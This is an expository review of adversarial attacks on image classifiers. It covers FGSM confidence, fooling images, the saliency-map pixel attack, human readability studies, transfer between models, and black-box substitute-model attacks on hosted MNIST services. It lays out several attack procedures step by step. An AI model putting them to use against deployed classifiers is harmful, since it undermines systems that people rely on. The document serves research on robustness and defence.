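The confidence of a wrong answer depends on the attack as well as the model. At the decision boundary, the top two classes have equal probability, so neither can have more than 50%. An attack that looks for the smallest distortion stops at the boundary or just beyond it. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) calls such attacks "zero-confidence" for this reason. FGSM moves the full ε even if a fraction of it would have changed the label, so it can go further past the boundary and produce a wrong answer with higher confidence.

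Suppose the correct class leads by 4 in a two-class linear model, and the classes' weights differ by an average of 0.05 per pixel. On a 784-pixel digit, FGSM then lowers the lead by 39.2ε.

| ε | Lead of the correct class | Predicted label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | correct | 98.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | correct | 52% |
| 0.11 | −0.31 | wrong | 58% |
| 0.15 | −1.88 | wrong | 87% |
| 0.25 | −5.8 | wrong | 99.7% |

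The model is the same in every row. Its confidence in wrong answers would look low under an attack that stopped at 0.11 and high under an attack at 0.25. Low confidence for one network under DeepFool and high confidence for another under FGSM therefore don't show which network is more overconfident.

The L2 attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 has an explicit setting for its stopping point, the margin $\kappa$ by which the target's logit must exceed the others. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call the results low-confidence adversarial examples when $\kappa = 0$, because the model only just gives them the target label. Setting $\kappa = 6$ requires a larger perturbation, because the objective keeps falling until the target leads every other logit by 6, which is a confidence of at least 97.8% in a ten-class network.

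Confidence is also a poor measure of how far past the decision boundary an attack has gone. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) tracked an attack on VGG-16, a large convolutional network. Confidence jumped to 100% almost at once, so it couldn't be used to tell later steps of the attack apart.

### Random noise as a test

If confidence grows with distance from the training images, an attacker may not need a real image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with rubbish-class inputs, which belong to none of the classes. They drew each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On such inputs, an ideal softmax model would spread its probability evenly over the classes, and an ideal model with separate outputs would give every class a score near zero. The researchers counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 50%.

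| Model | Dataset | Error rate on noise | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | undefined |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The MNIST rows use 10,000 samples and the CIFAR-10 row uses 1,000. Changing only the maxout network's output layer, to ten separate outputs, removed almost a third of its errors because separate outputs can all be low. Most of the errors remained because the scores going into those outputs still came from linear pieces.

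These inputs are an easy case for the argument. About two thirds of their values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they are not valid MNIST images, and their L2 length of about 28 is nearly three times that of a digit with 100 fully inked pixels. Hein and colleagues used milder noise, blurred and kept within the valid range. Their MNIST network had a mean confidence of 46.3%, compared with 92.8% in the 2014 test, and their CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 82.5%. They then searched within an L∞ distance of 0.3 of each noise image for the input that gave the highest confidence. The mean confidence rose to 100.0% on both networks, although the images still looked like noise.

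The distribution of wrong labels was very uneven. Of the maxout network's false positives on MNIST, 45.3% were labeled as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were labeled as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. Random sampling is therefore not enough to find a noise image that the network labels as an airplane.

### Evolved images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, set out to produce an image for every class. Their method was an evolutionary algorithm:

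1. Start with random images, and keep the best image so far for each class.
2. Pick one of the kept images at random and change it slightly, also at random.
3. Run the network on the new image.
4. Wherever the network's confidence in a class is higher than for the kept image, replace the kept image with the new one.

The experiments used two ways of representing an image. In the direct encoding, each pixel is a number that changes independently, so the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small formula maps each pixel's position to its shade, which produces stripes, symmetry and repetition.

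The target was a LeNet with a test error of 0.94% on MNIST. In fewer than 50 generations, every run with the direct encoding produced images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. After 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% with both encodings. None of the directly encoded images looked like digits, but some images from the other encoding had a feature of the class, such as a vertical bar for a 1.

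High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. The median was 21.59% after 20,000 generations with the direct encoding, and 88.11% after 5,000 with the indirect one. One possible reason is that ImageNet has many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, so an image that scores high for one breed also scores for similar breeds, and the softmax divides the probability among them.

The median confidence of 99.99% isn't comparable to the 92.8% that Goodfellow and colleagues found on Gaussian noise, because the algorithm selects images for high confidence. Its median shows that such images are easy to find, while the noise test shows how the network responds to unselected inputs.

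Goodfellow and colleagues replied that evolution was "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. For a chosen class $i$, they took a Gaussian sample $x$ and added a single gradient step, $\epsilon \nabla_x p(y = i \mid x)$, starting again with a new sample if that failed. On CIFAR-10, one step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. It always worked for frogs and trucks. Airplanes were the hardest class, with a 24.7% success rate, so each airplane image took about four attempts on average.

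In their reply, Goodfellow and colleagues make a good case that the complex patterns in the evolved images came from the search method and that false positives do not require them. But their test was less strict, because their airplane images needed only 50% confidence and were sampled from a distribution with no limit on pixel values. The evolved images reached 99.99% confidence while staying within the normal pixel range of an image file.

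Nguyen and colleagues proposed a related explanation, that a classifier divides the space of all images among its classes, so the region for each class can be much larger than the part that real examples occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence. They suggested that a generative model might do better because it also estimates how likely the image itself is. Hein and colleagues were less hopeful, citing later reports that generative models can assign high likelihood to images from outside their training classes.

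### Adding a class for rubbish

To teach LeNet to recognise meaningless images, Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class to MNIST, filled it with 6,000 evolved images and retrained the network. When they ran the algorithm again, it still found unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. They repeated this for 15 rounds, until the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, without any improvement. On ImageNet, one round of retraining lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

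Training on random noise gave similarly narrow protection. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a maxout network's error rate on Gaussian noise to zero, but a single FGSM step from the same noise still produced false positives. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low-confidence predictions on noise, and its mean confidence fell to 10.0%, the lowest possible value. Searching near each noise image for higher-confidence images brought the mean back up to 98.5%. It stayed low after the search, at 11.2%, only when they also ran that search during training.

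Another approach is to design the extra class so that it gets the highest probability far from the training data. The traditional choice, a constant output, cannot do this in a piecewise linear network, because the other classes' growing logits eventually exceed any constant. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a network with its proposed extra class cannot become arbitrarily confident in the original classes. In ReLU networks, the extra class dominates far from the training data. The proof concerns distant inputs, so it does not protect against adversarial examples, which lie close to real images.

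Ordinary networks were still confident in wrong answers in 2026. Salvatore and colleagues started from uniform noise within the valid pixel range and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident in a chosen class. The sets of confident inputs they sampled this way on CIFAR-10 have nearly 3,060 dimensions. On ImageNet, the corresponding sets for a standard residual network have more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528.

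### Rejecting answers below a threshold

On the 2014 averages, the RBF network seems well suited to rejecting answers below a confidence threshold. A threshold of 10%, for example, is far above its average confidence on mistakes and far below its average on unaltered images. But Goodfellow and colleagues say that RBF units cannot generalise very well. The RBF classifier that LeCun and colleagues list for MNIST has a test error of 3.6%, almost four times that of the maxout network. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with quadratic units, but every version that resisted the attack had a high error rate even on its training images.

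The RBF result also comes from an untargeted attack that wasn't designed to beat a threshold. An attacker who knew about the threshold would move the image towards the centre of another class. That may well require changing pixels by more than 0.25, but the 2014 experiment did not test it.

Early results on ordinary networks suggested that a confidence threshold could reject many adversarial examples. *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017) combined networks that each specialise in some of the classes, and the ensemble had low confidence on most of the adversarial examples it misclassified. Raising the threshold rejected more of them, but also more of the ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, *SafetyNet* (2017) found that a confidence threshold rejected few ordinary images and many adversarial ones. In that test the attack also had to get past a separate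 detector, and the examples that did tended to have low confidence.

These results depend on the attacker producing examples that the network misclassifies with low confidence. Carlini and Wagner had proposed testing defences with high-confidence examples in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016). In 2017 they tried such examples against ten methods for detecting adversarial images, most of them more elaborate than a threshold. Six became significantly less effective, even though the attack ignored the detector. When the attacker knew the detector's parameters, all ten failed. But high confidence does not always help an attacker. Two detectors trained on low-confidence examples also caught high-confidence ones, and *SafetyNet* found confident examples easier to detect from the network's internal activity.

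Hein and colleagues tested how well a plain confidence threshold on an ordinary network separates ordinary images from adversarial ones. They attacked with many small gradient steps, up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and calculated how often the network was more confident on an ordinary image than on an adversarial one. Chance would give 50%, but they found 35.8% on MNIST and 3.4% on CIFAR-10, so the networks were usually more confident on the adversarial images. A threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 99.2% of adversarial ones on MNIST and practically all of them on CIFAR-10. Both perturbation sizes are large, and the one for CIFAR-10 is about three times today's usual limit, so the threshold would probably be of some use against a weaker attack.

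Later measurements account for the attacker's choice among adversarial examples. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) collects the adversarial examples from all attacks on a test image, keeps the one with the highest confidence, and counts an error if that confidence passes a threshold. With a threshold of zero, the result is the ordinary adversarial error rate.

An attacker can also try to make a model abstain. *Calibration Attacks* describes attacks that raise or lower a model's confidence without changing the label. Lowering it makes a system with a confidence threshold reject images that it would have classified correctly. An error rate computed only on accepted answers does not count these rejections.

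Rejecting wrong answers under attack was still an open problem in July 2026. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared a wide range of adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. Several methods improved robust accuracy but became worse at assigning higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones, so more of the remaining mistakes could pass an uncertainty threshold. They report better results on both counts for their own method, which trains the network to keep both its label and its uncertainty stable when an attack perturbs the image.

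## Targeted attacks measured in changed pixels

FGSM changes every pixel a little. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues built a targeted attack that instead changes a few pixels as far as the pixel range allows. They measured a perturbation by the share of pixels it changed, which is the L0 distance divided by the number of pixels. They expected small L0 distances to matter most for inputs such as malware files, which an attacker cannot alter as freely as a picture.

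### Choosing the pixels

The attack first computes what Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative, the derivative of every output $F_j$ with respect to every pixel $x_i$. For an MNIST network, that is 784 × 10 = 7,840 numbers, whereas the gradient of the loss, which FGSM uses, has only one number per pixel. The forward derivative lets an attacker tell which pixels raise the target class's output and which lower the other classes' outputs.

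For a target class $t$, define

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The saliency score of pixel $i$ is $\alpha_i\,|\beta_i|$ if $\alpha_i > 0$ and $\beta_i < 0$, and zero otherwise. A high score means that brightening the pixel raises the target's output and lowers the sum of the other outputs.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds the derivatives of two pixels and scores the pair. Suppose one pixel has $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and another has $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = -6$. Each fails one condition, but their sums, $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, meet both and give a score of 26.6.

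The attack then works like this:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels that the attack has not yet changed.
3. Set both pixels of the best pair to full intensity.
4. Stop if the network now gives the target label or if the attack has reached its distortion limit. Otherwise, repeat.

Papernot and colleagues limited the attack to changing 14.5% of the pixels. At two pixels per step, this allows 56 steps, or 112 pixels. The attack never undoes a choice, so it can change more pixels than necessary.

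They took the derivatives from the logits, because softmax makes the derivatives of the probabilities extreme. Carlini and Wagner point out that the score then treats all logits as equally important. If a change would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the attack rejects it, even though the least likely class has almost no chance of becoming the label. Carlini and Wagner tested the attack with logits and with probabilities, using random targets. On MNIST, the probability version changed fewer pixels, an average of 45 compared with 56 for the logit version. On CIFAR-10, the logit version changed fewer, 58 compared with 110.

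Scoring every pair of pixels takes a lot of computation on large images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs, but Carlini and Wagner estimated that their ImageNet network would require $2^{36}$ operations at every step. The attack succeeded far less often without pairs, so they counted it as failing on ImageNet.

### Results on LeNet

Papernot and colleagues attacked a LeNet that classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They first attacked one image of each digit, with no limit on distortion. The attack made the network assign all nine wrong labels to each of the ten images, changing between 2 and 108 pixels.

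The main experiment used 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets, with nine targets per image, for a total of 270,000 attacks. The attack produced the chosen label in 97.10% of cases, and the rate was nearly the same for all three sets. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Each took less than a second.

Including failed attacks raises the reported average to 4.44%. If every failed attack had stopped at 112 pixels, the average would be about 4.3%, so the published figures do not quite agree.

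A version that blanks pixels instead of filling them in succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attacks. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink leaves the network with less information to classify. A simpler possible reason is that this version has far fewer pixels to choose from, because most of a digit's pixels are already blank. Its successful attacks changed slightly fewer pixels, an average of 3.62%, but that figure excludes the 35.3% of attacks that failed.

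The 32 pixels are an upper bound on the number an attacker needs to change. When Carlini and Wagner ran the saliency-map attack on their own MNIST network, it changed an average of 56 pixels for a random target, while their L0 attack changed 16. Their saliency-map average exceeds 32 partly because they set no limit on the number of changed pixels, so it includes attacks that Papernot and colleagues would have counted as failures.

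Pixel-count attacks are still less common than attacks in L2 or L∞ distance. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, call them the least studied kind and note that finding the smallest set of pixels is NP-hard. Their own attack replaces the count with a smooth formula that gradient descent can minimise:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$, and $\sigma$ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as almost 1, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. After each step, the attack resets the smallest changes to zero. Cinà and colleagues count any wrong label as a success and report the median number of changed values, so their results are not directly comparable with the 4.02% average for chosen labels.

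### Easy and hard digit pairs

The success rate depended on both the original digit and the target. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. The targets 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

Papernot and colleagues wanted a single number for each pair that reflected both the success rate and the distortion. They ran the attack with nine distortion limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and recorded the success rate $\tau$ and average distortion $\varepsilon$ at each. The hardness of turning source digit $s$ into target digit $t$ is the area under the curve of distortion against success rate:

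$$H(s,t) = \int_\tau \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

If raising the limit increases the success rate from 50% to 90% and the average distortion from 2% to 4%, that step adds 0.4 × 3% = 1.2% to the hardness. If a pair never reaches 100% success, the area leaves out its most difficult images, so the measure understates the pair's hardness.

Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. For hard pairs, the attack had to change more pixels to leave the original class, but after that it needed about as many as for other pairs to reach the target. They connect this with the network's higher confidence in some digits. That may explain why some digits are hard to change, but not why 1 is such a hard target.

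The attack can only add ink, which probably explains part of the pattern. Extra strokes can turn a 1 into many other digits, but turning an 8 into a 1 requires removing ink. Carlini and Wagner found that their own network labelled an image with every pixel at 0 as a 1, and an image with every pixel at full intensity as an 8, which fits this explanation. Adding ink therefore tends to move an image away from 1 and towards 8. If this is right, the hardness values depend on the attack as well as the network, and an attack that could also remove ink might rank the pairs differently.

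Computing hardness requires running thousands of attacks, so Papernot and colleagues proposed an estimate that takes less computation. They call it adversarial distance, and define it as the share of pixels, or in practice pairs of pixels, that have a saliency score of zero before the attack begins. Averaged over 1,000 images, it showed a pattern across digit pairs similar to that of hardness. They suggested using the lowest value over all images and targets as a measure of a network's robustness. However, adversarial distance reflects how many pixels would help an attacker and does not estimate how many the attacker has to change.

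### Targeted and untargeted success rates

A targeted success rate is the share of image-target pairs for which the network gives the chosen label, while an untargeted rate is the share of images that receive any wrong label. The saliency-map attack on LeNet would have an untargeted success rate of at least 97.10%, because one success among the nine targets would be enough for each image.

A targeted rate is a stricter test of an attack because the network must give the label the attacker chose. A network guessing at random among ten labels is wrong 90% of the time but gives any particular label only 10% of the time, so a targeted rate of 97.10% means the attack controls which label the network gives.

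The difference between the easiest and hardest target labels is large for weak attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, FGSM always reached the easiest wrong label but never the hardest, so an untargeted test would have made it look as reliable as their own attacks. The saliency-map attack reached the hardest label for 98% of images, but it changed an average of 180 pixels, compared with 20 for the easiest label. Most of those successes would probably have counted as failures under the 112-pixel limit, so a targeted success rate means little without the distortion limit.

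A low targeted rate does not show that a network is robust, because any wrong label harms someone who relies on the classifier to read digits correctly. The untargeted rate is more relevant for that purpose. The saliency-map attack's 97.10% targeted rate is not directly comparable with the maxout network's 89.4% untargeted error rate under FGSM. The saliency-map attack had a harder goal, but it could change each chosen pixel by the full range, while FGSM could change each pixel by only a quarter of that range.

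### Whether people still read the same digit

Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read the altered digits, using 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants said whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. Few other researchers of the period directly checked whether the correct label still applied after an attack.

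Participants read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They read about 90% correctly when the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. The 14.29% threshold equals 112 pixels, the most the attack could change in the main experiment. In a further test, Papernot and colleagues varied how much the attack changed each chosen pixel's value. When the change was at most 0.7 of the full range, people read the digits about as well as unaltered ones.

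Below the threshold, participants misread about one in ten altered digits and one in twenty unaltered ones. So perhaps one in twenty of the attack's successes was not a genuine error by the network, because the alteration had made the digit ambiguous or turned it into another digit. The study measured only whether people could read the digits, and a participant could easily notice stray specks and still recognise a 4. The results therefore do not establish Papernot and colleagues' claim that people cannot perceive the perturbation.

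Later studies found that the number of changed pixels does not by itself determine whether a digit stays readable. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) repeated the test with the same attack and with digits that a team member had edited by hand to mislead both people and the network. They ran similar tests on CIFAR-10 with two sets of adversarial images at the same distance from the originals, one made to look like the originals and the other made to look different.

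| Images shown | Size of change | Correct answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, saliency-map attack | up to 14.29% of pixels | 90% | Papernot and colleagues |
| MNIST, saliency-map attack | over 14.29% of pixels | 71% | Papernot and colleagues |
| MNIST, saliency-map attack | 4.90% of pixels on average | 97% | Sharif and colleagues |
| MNIST, edited by hand | 4.48% of pixels on average | 3% | Sharif and colleagues |
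| CIFAR-10, made to look similar | L2 distance of 6 | 89% | Sharif and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, made to look different | L2 distance of 6 | 57% | Sharif and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, made to look similar | L∞ distance of 0.1 | 79% | Sharif and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, made to look different | L∞ distance of 0.1 | 36% | Sharif and colleagues |

The 2015 result therefore holds up for the saliency-map attack but does not extend to every change of the same size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made the same point with an automated method. They altered 100 digits by adding or removing parts of strokes, and for 55 of them at least 70% of the people asked agreed on a new digit. Those 55 changes averaged 26 pixels, compared with 32 for the saliency-map attack. An ordinary network gave the new digit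 for such images 80% of the time, and a test that assumed the original label would have counted these correct answers as errors.

The 2015 study also cannot show that a digit keeps its label after a perturbation measured in L2 or L∞ distance. Turning 32 blank pixels fully on changes the image by an L2 distance of $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ and an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible. People could still read most digits after such changes because the changes covered a small part of the image. FGSM at ε = 0.25 has a similar L2 distance, 7.0, but spreads the change over the whole image, and Papernot and colleagues did not test how people read such images. Tramèr and colleagues tested somewhat larger L∞ changes, designed to alter the digit. At a limit of 0.3, their automated method changed which digit people saw in 21% of cases. At 0.4, the automated method succeeded in 37% of cases and editing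 by hand in 88%.

Sharif and colleagues allowed a distance of 6 in their CIFAR-10 tests, much more than most attacks need. For a random target, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average distance of 0.33 on an ordinary network. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore a reason for caution about large distance limits, but they do not suggest that the smallest adversarial perturbations change what people see.

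In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues compared people's judgements with the whole family of distances that includes L0, L2 and L∞, and with several alternatives. None matched human perception. Sharif and colleagues recommend that researchers test adversarial images on people as well as reporting a distance.

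## Error rates on models the attack was not built for

If an adversarial example were an accident of one training run, a second network should classify it correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by measuring transfer, the share of adversarial examples made on one model that other models misclassify. For a source model $A$, a tested model $B$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the transfer rate is

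$$T(A \to B) = \Pr_x\left[B(x'_A) \neq y\right]$$

where $x'_A$ is the adversarial example made on $A$. Model $B$ also misclassifies some unaltered images, so the errors added by the attack are $T(A \to B)$ minus $B$'s ordinary error rate.

### Six MNIST models tested on each other's examples

The table below uses the six models whose smallest distortions Szegedy and colleagues measured on training images. Each row is a set of adversarial examples made on the model named at the left, and each column is a model that classified them.

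| Made on | Average distortion | Softmax, λ = 0.0001 | Softmax, λ = 0.01 | Softmax, λ = 1 | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Softmax, λ = 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Softmax, λ = 0.01 | 0.10 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
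| 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |

Adversarial examples built for the lightly regularised softmax model (λ = 0.0001) cause an error rate of 22.7% on the heavily regularised one (λ = 1), only 1.5 percentage points above its error rate of 21.2% on unaltered images. Examples built for the heavily regularised model cause an error rate of 71.9% on the lightly regularised one, 65 points above its usual 6.7%.

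Even the 1.5 points may be due to chance. Szegedy and colleagues describe the results as errors on the training set, but they probably tested about 256 images per cell, because nearly all the percentages for altered images match multiples of 1/256 after rounding. With 256 images, an error rate near 22% has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

The softmax models with λ = 0.01 and λ = 1 needed the largest distortions, and their examples caused the most errors on every other model. Distortion size does not fully explain the transfer, though. Examples from the λ = 0.01 model caused error rates of 35.9% and 27.3% on the two sigmoid networks, while Gaussian noise with the same average distortion, 0.1, caused no errors on either. Similarity between the source and target models also seems to matter. The 100-100-10 network misclassified 20.3% of the examples from the other sigmoid network but only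 9.4% of those from the autoencoder, which were larger.

### Networks trained on different images

All six models learned from the same images, which might have given them the same weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues therefore also tested transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the training set. They trained a 100-100-10 and a 123-456-10 network on the first half and another 100-100-10 network on the second. They attacked test images, then repeated the test after enlarging every perturbation to a root-mean-square size of 0.1.

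| Images | 100-100-10, first half | 123-456-10, first half | 100-100-10, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Made on 100-100-10, first half (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made on 123-456-10, first half (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made on 100-100-10, second half (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| First row of examples, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
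| Second row of examples, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Third row of examples, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

At the smallest distortion, examples built for the first half's 100-100-10 network raised the error of its counterpart from 2.1% to 5.9%. If the sample was again 256 images, that is 15 errors instead of the expected five or so, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. When the distortion was enlarged from 0.062 to 0.1, the same examples caused an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of equal size. Szegedy and colleagues put the average enlargement at 40%, but these figures give an increase of 61%.

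Sharing training images mattered more in this experiment than sharing an architecture. The two networks trained on the first half have different layers, yet each misclassified at least 96% of the enlarged examples built for the other. The two 100-100-10 networks have identical layers but different training images, and they misclassified 43% and 27% of each other's enlarged examples. Both halves come from one collection, whose digits were all resized and centred the same way, so the experiment does not measure transfer between independently collected datasets.

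### Why larger perturbations transfer more often

A smallest-distortion attack stops at the source model's decision boundary, but the tested model's boundary lies somewhere else and usually faces a slightly different way. Suppose it is flat, at a distance $d_B$ from the image, and that the perturbation has length $s$ and makes an angle $\theta$ with the shortest path to it. The perturbation then crosses the boundary only if

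$$s \cos\theta > d_B$$

For the two 100-100-10 networks trained on different halves, the average distances are 0.062 and 0.058. If those averages are typical, a perturbation that only just fools the first network also fools the second when $\cos\theta$ exceeds 0.058/0.062 = 0.94, so the angle must be below about 21 degrees. At a size of 0.1, $\cos\theta$ only has to exceed 0.58, which allows any angle up to about 55 degrees. A larger perturbation can therefore fool the second network with a less accurate direction, even though the two networks are no more alike.

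The formula also explains the lopsided results between the softmax models. An average perturbation from the λ = 1 model is 0.14 in size and has to cover a distance of 0.062 on the λ = 0.0001 model, so $\cos\theta$ only needs to exceed 0.44. An average perturbation from the λ = 0.0001 model is 0.062 in size and would have to cover 0.14 on the λ = 1 model, which is impossible even if the directions match exactly. The low transfer rate from the λ = 0.0001 model to the λ = 1 model is therefore not evidence that the two have different weaknesses.

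### Whether models make the same mistake

Two models can misclassify the same adversarial example but give it different wrong labels. To measure how often the labels match, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave the ones it misclassified to a softmax regression model and a shallow RBF network.

| Tested model | Same wrong label, all examples that fooled maxout | Same wrong label, examples that fooled both models |
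|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The second column leaves out examples that the tested model classified correctly, so it measures how often the two models chose the same wrong class when both were wrong. Dividing the first column by the second gives the share of the maxout network's mistakes on which the tested model was also wrong, about 65% for softmax regression and 29% for the RBF network.

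Goodfellow and colleagues used this test to support a stronger version of their linearity hypothesis. They proposed that neural networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier would have nearly the same weights when trained on different subsets of the data, so perturbations in the same direction would fool different networks into choosing the same wrong class.

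The 84.6% is less impressive than it seems, because there is no good figure for agreement by chance. Real errors are far from evenly spread over the nine wrong digits, so the 11% agreement that an even spread would produce is too low a baseline. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reports that one network labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25. Any two models that confuse 3s with 8s will often agree, whether or not either is close to linear.

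The RBF network gives a rough idea of the background rate of agreement. It chose the maxout network's wrong label 54.3% of the time and softmax regression's 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network has a strong linear component, but the resemblance between certain digits could produce the same figures. Softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 30 points more often than the RBF network did, which is better evidence for a shared linear part. However, about 35% of the examples that fooled the maxout network did not fool softmax regression, even though softmax regression is very fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis does not explain all of the shared mistakes.

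Models also agree less often on the wrong label when the attacker chooses it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a 2020 survey, describes a 2017 study by Liu and colleagues that used large models and a large dataset. They easily found untargeted examples that transferred, but targeted examples rarely kept their chosen label on another model. An untargeted attack tends to push an image towards the wrong class it most resembles, which is likely to be the same for both models. A chosen target may be close to the image for one model but far from it for the other.

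### Substitute models and hosted classifiers

To use transfer, an attacker needs a source model similar to the target. Szegedy's group had trained theirs on thousands of labelled digits. Papernot and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who has a handful of images and can only send inputs to the target and read the label it returns. The attacker trains a substitute model on those labels:

1. Collect a small set of seed images, such as ten of each digit.
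2. Choose an architecture suited to the task.
3. Ask the target for the label of every image in the set.
4. Train the substitute on these labels.
5. For each image, compute how the substitute's output for the target's label changes with each pixel. Move every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of that derivative, and add the result to the set.
6. Return to step 3 with the larger set.

Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 seeds require 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help locate the target's boundaries. Substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn. Once the substitute is ready, the attacker runs FGSM on it and sends the resulting images to the target.

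The first hosted target was a neural network that the company MetaMind trained automatically on 50,000 MNIST images that Papernot and colleagues uploaded. It classified 94.97% of unaltered digits correctly. With a substitute seeded with 150 images from the MNIST test set and ε = 0.3, the attack caused an error rate of 84.24%. With a substitute seeded with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, the error rate was 78.72%, so the attack did not need real MNIST images. This second substitute was evidently useful for the attack even though it classified only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with 81.2% for the first.

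Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked MNIST classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google in the same way. They reduced the number of queries by adding only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third round and by periodically reversing the direction of the step.

| Target | Error on unaltered digits | Substitute | 800 queries | 2,000 queries, refined method | 6,400 queries |
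|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.83% | Neural network | 87.44% | 95.68% | 96.78% |
| Amazon | 7.83% | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 95.83% | 96.43% |
| Google | 8% | Neural network | 84.50% | 91.57% | 97.17% |
| Google | 8% | Logistic regression | 88.94% | 97.72% | 92.05% |

All of these rates are for ε = 0.3. They are much higher than noise would cause. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 gave the lightly regularised softmax model of 2013 an error rate of 15.6%.

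The Amazon result is less surprising than it may seem, because Amazon's documentation describes the model as multinomial logistic regression, also called softmax regression, and FGSM had already caused a 99.9% error rate on such a model at ε = 0.25. Google did not disclose its method. The researchers had supplied the training data for all three targets. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for models trained on a customer's own data, unlike the company's ready-made Vision service, which Google had trained on its own large image collection. The 2016 results show that an attacker does not need a model's parameters or training set, but the researchers obtained them on an easy dataset with fairly weak classifiers.

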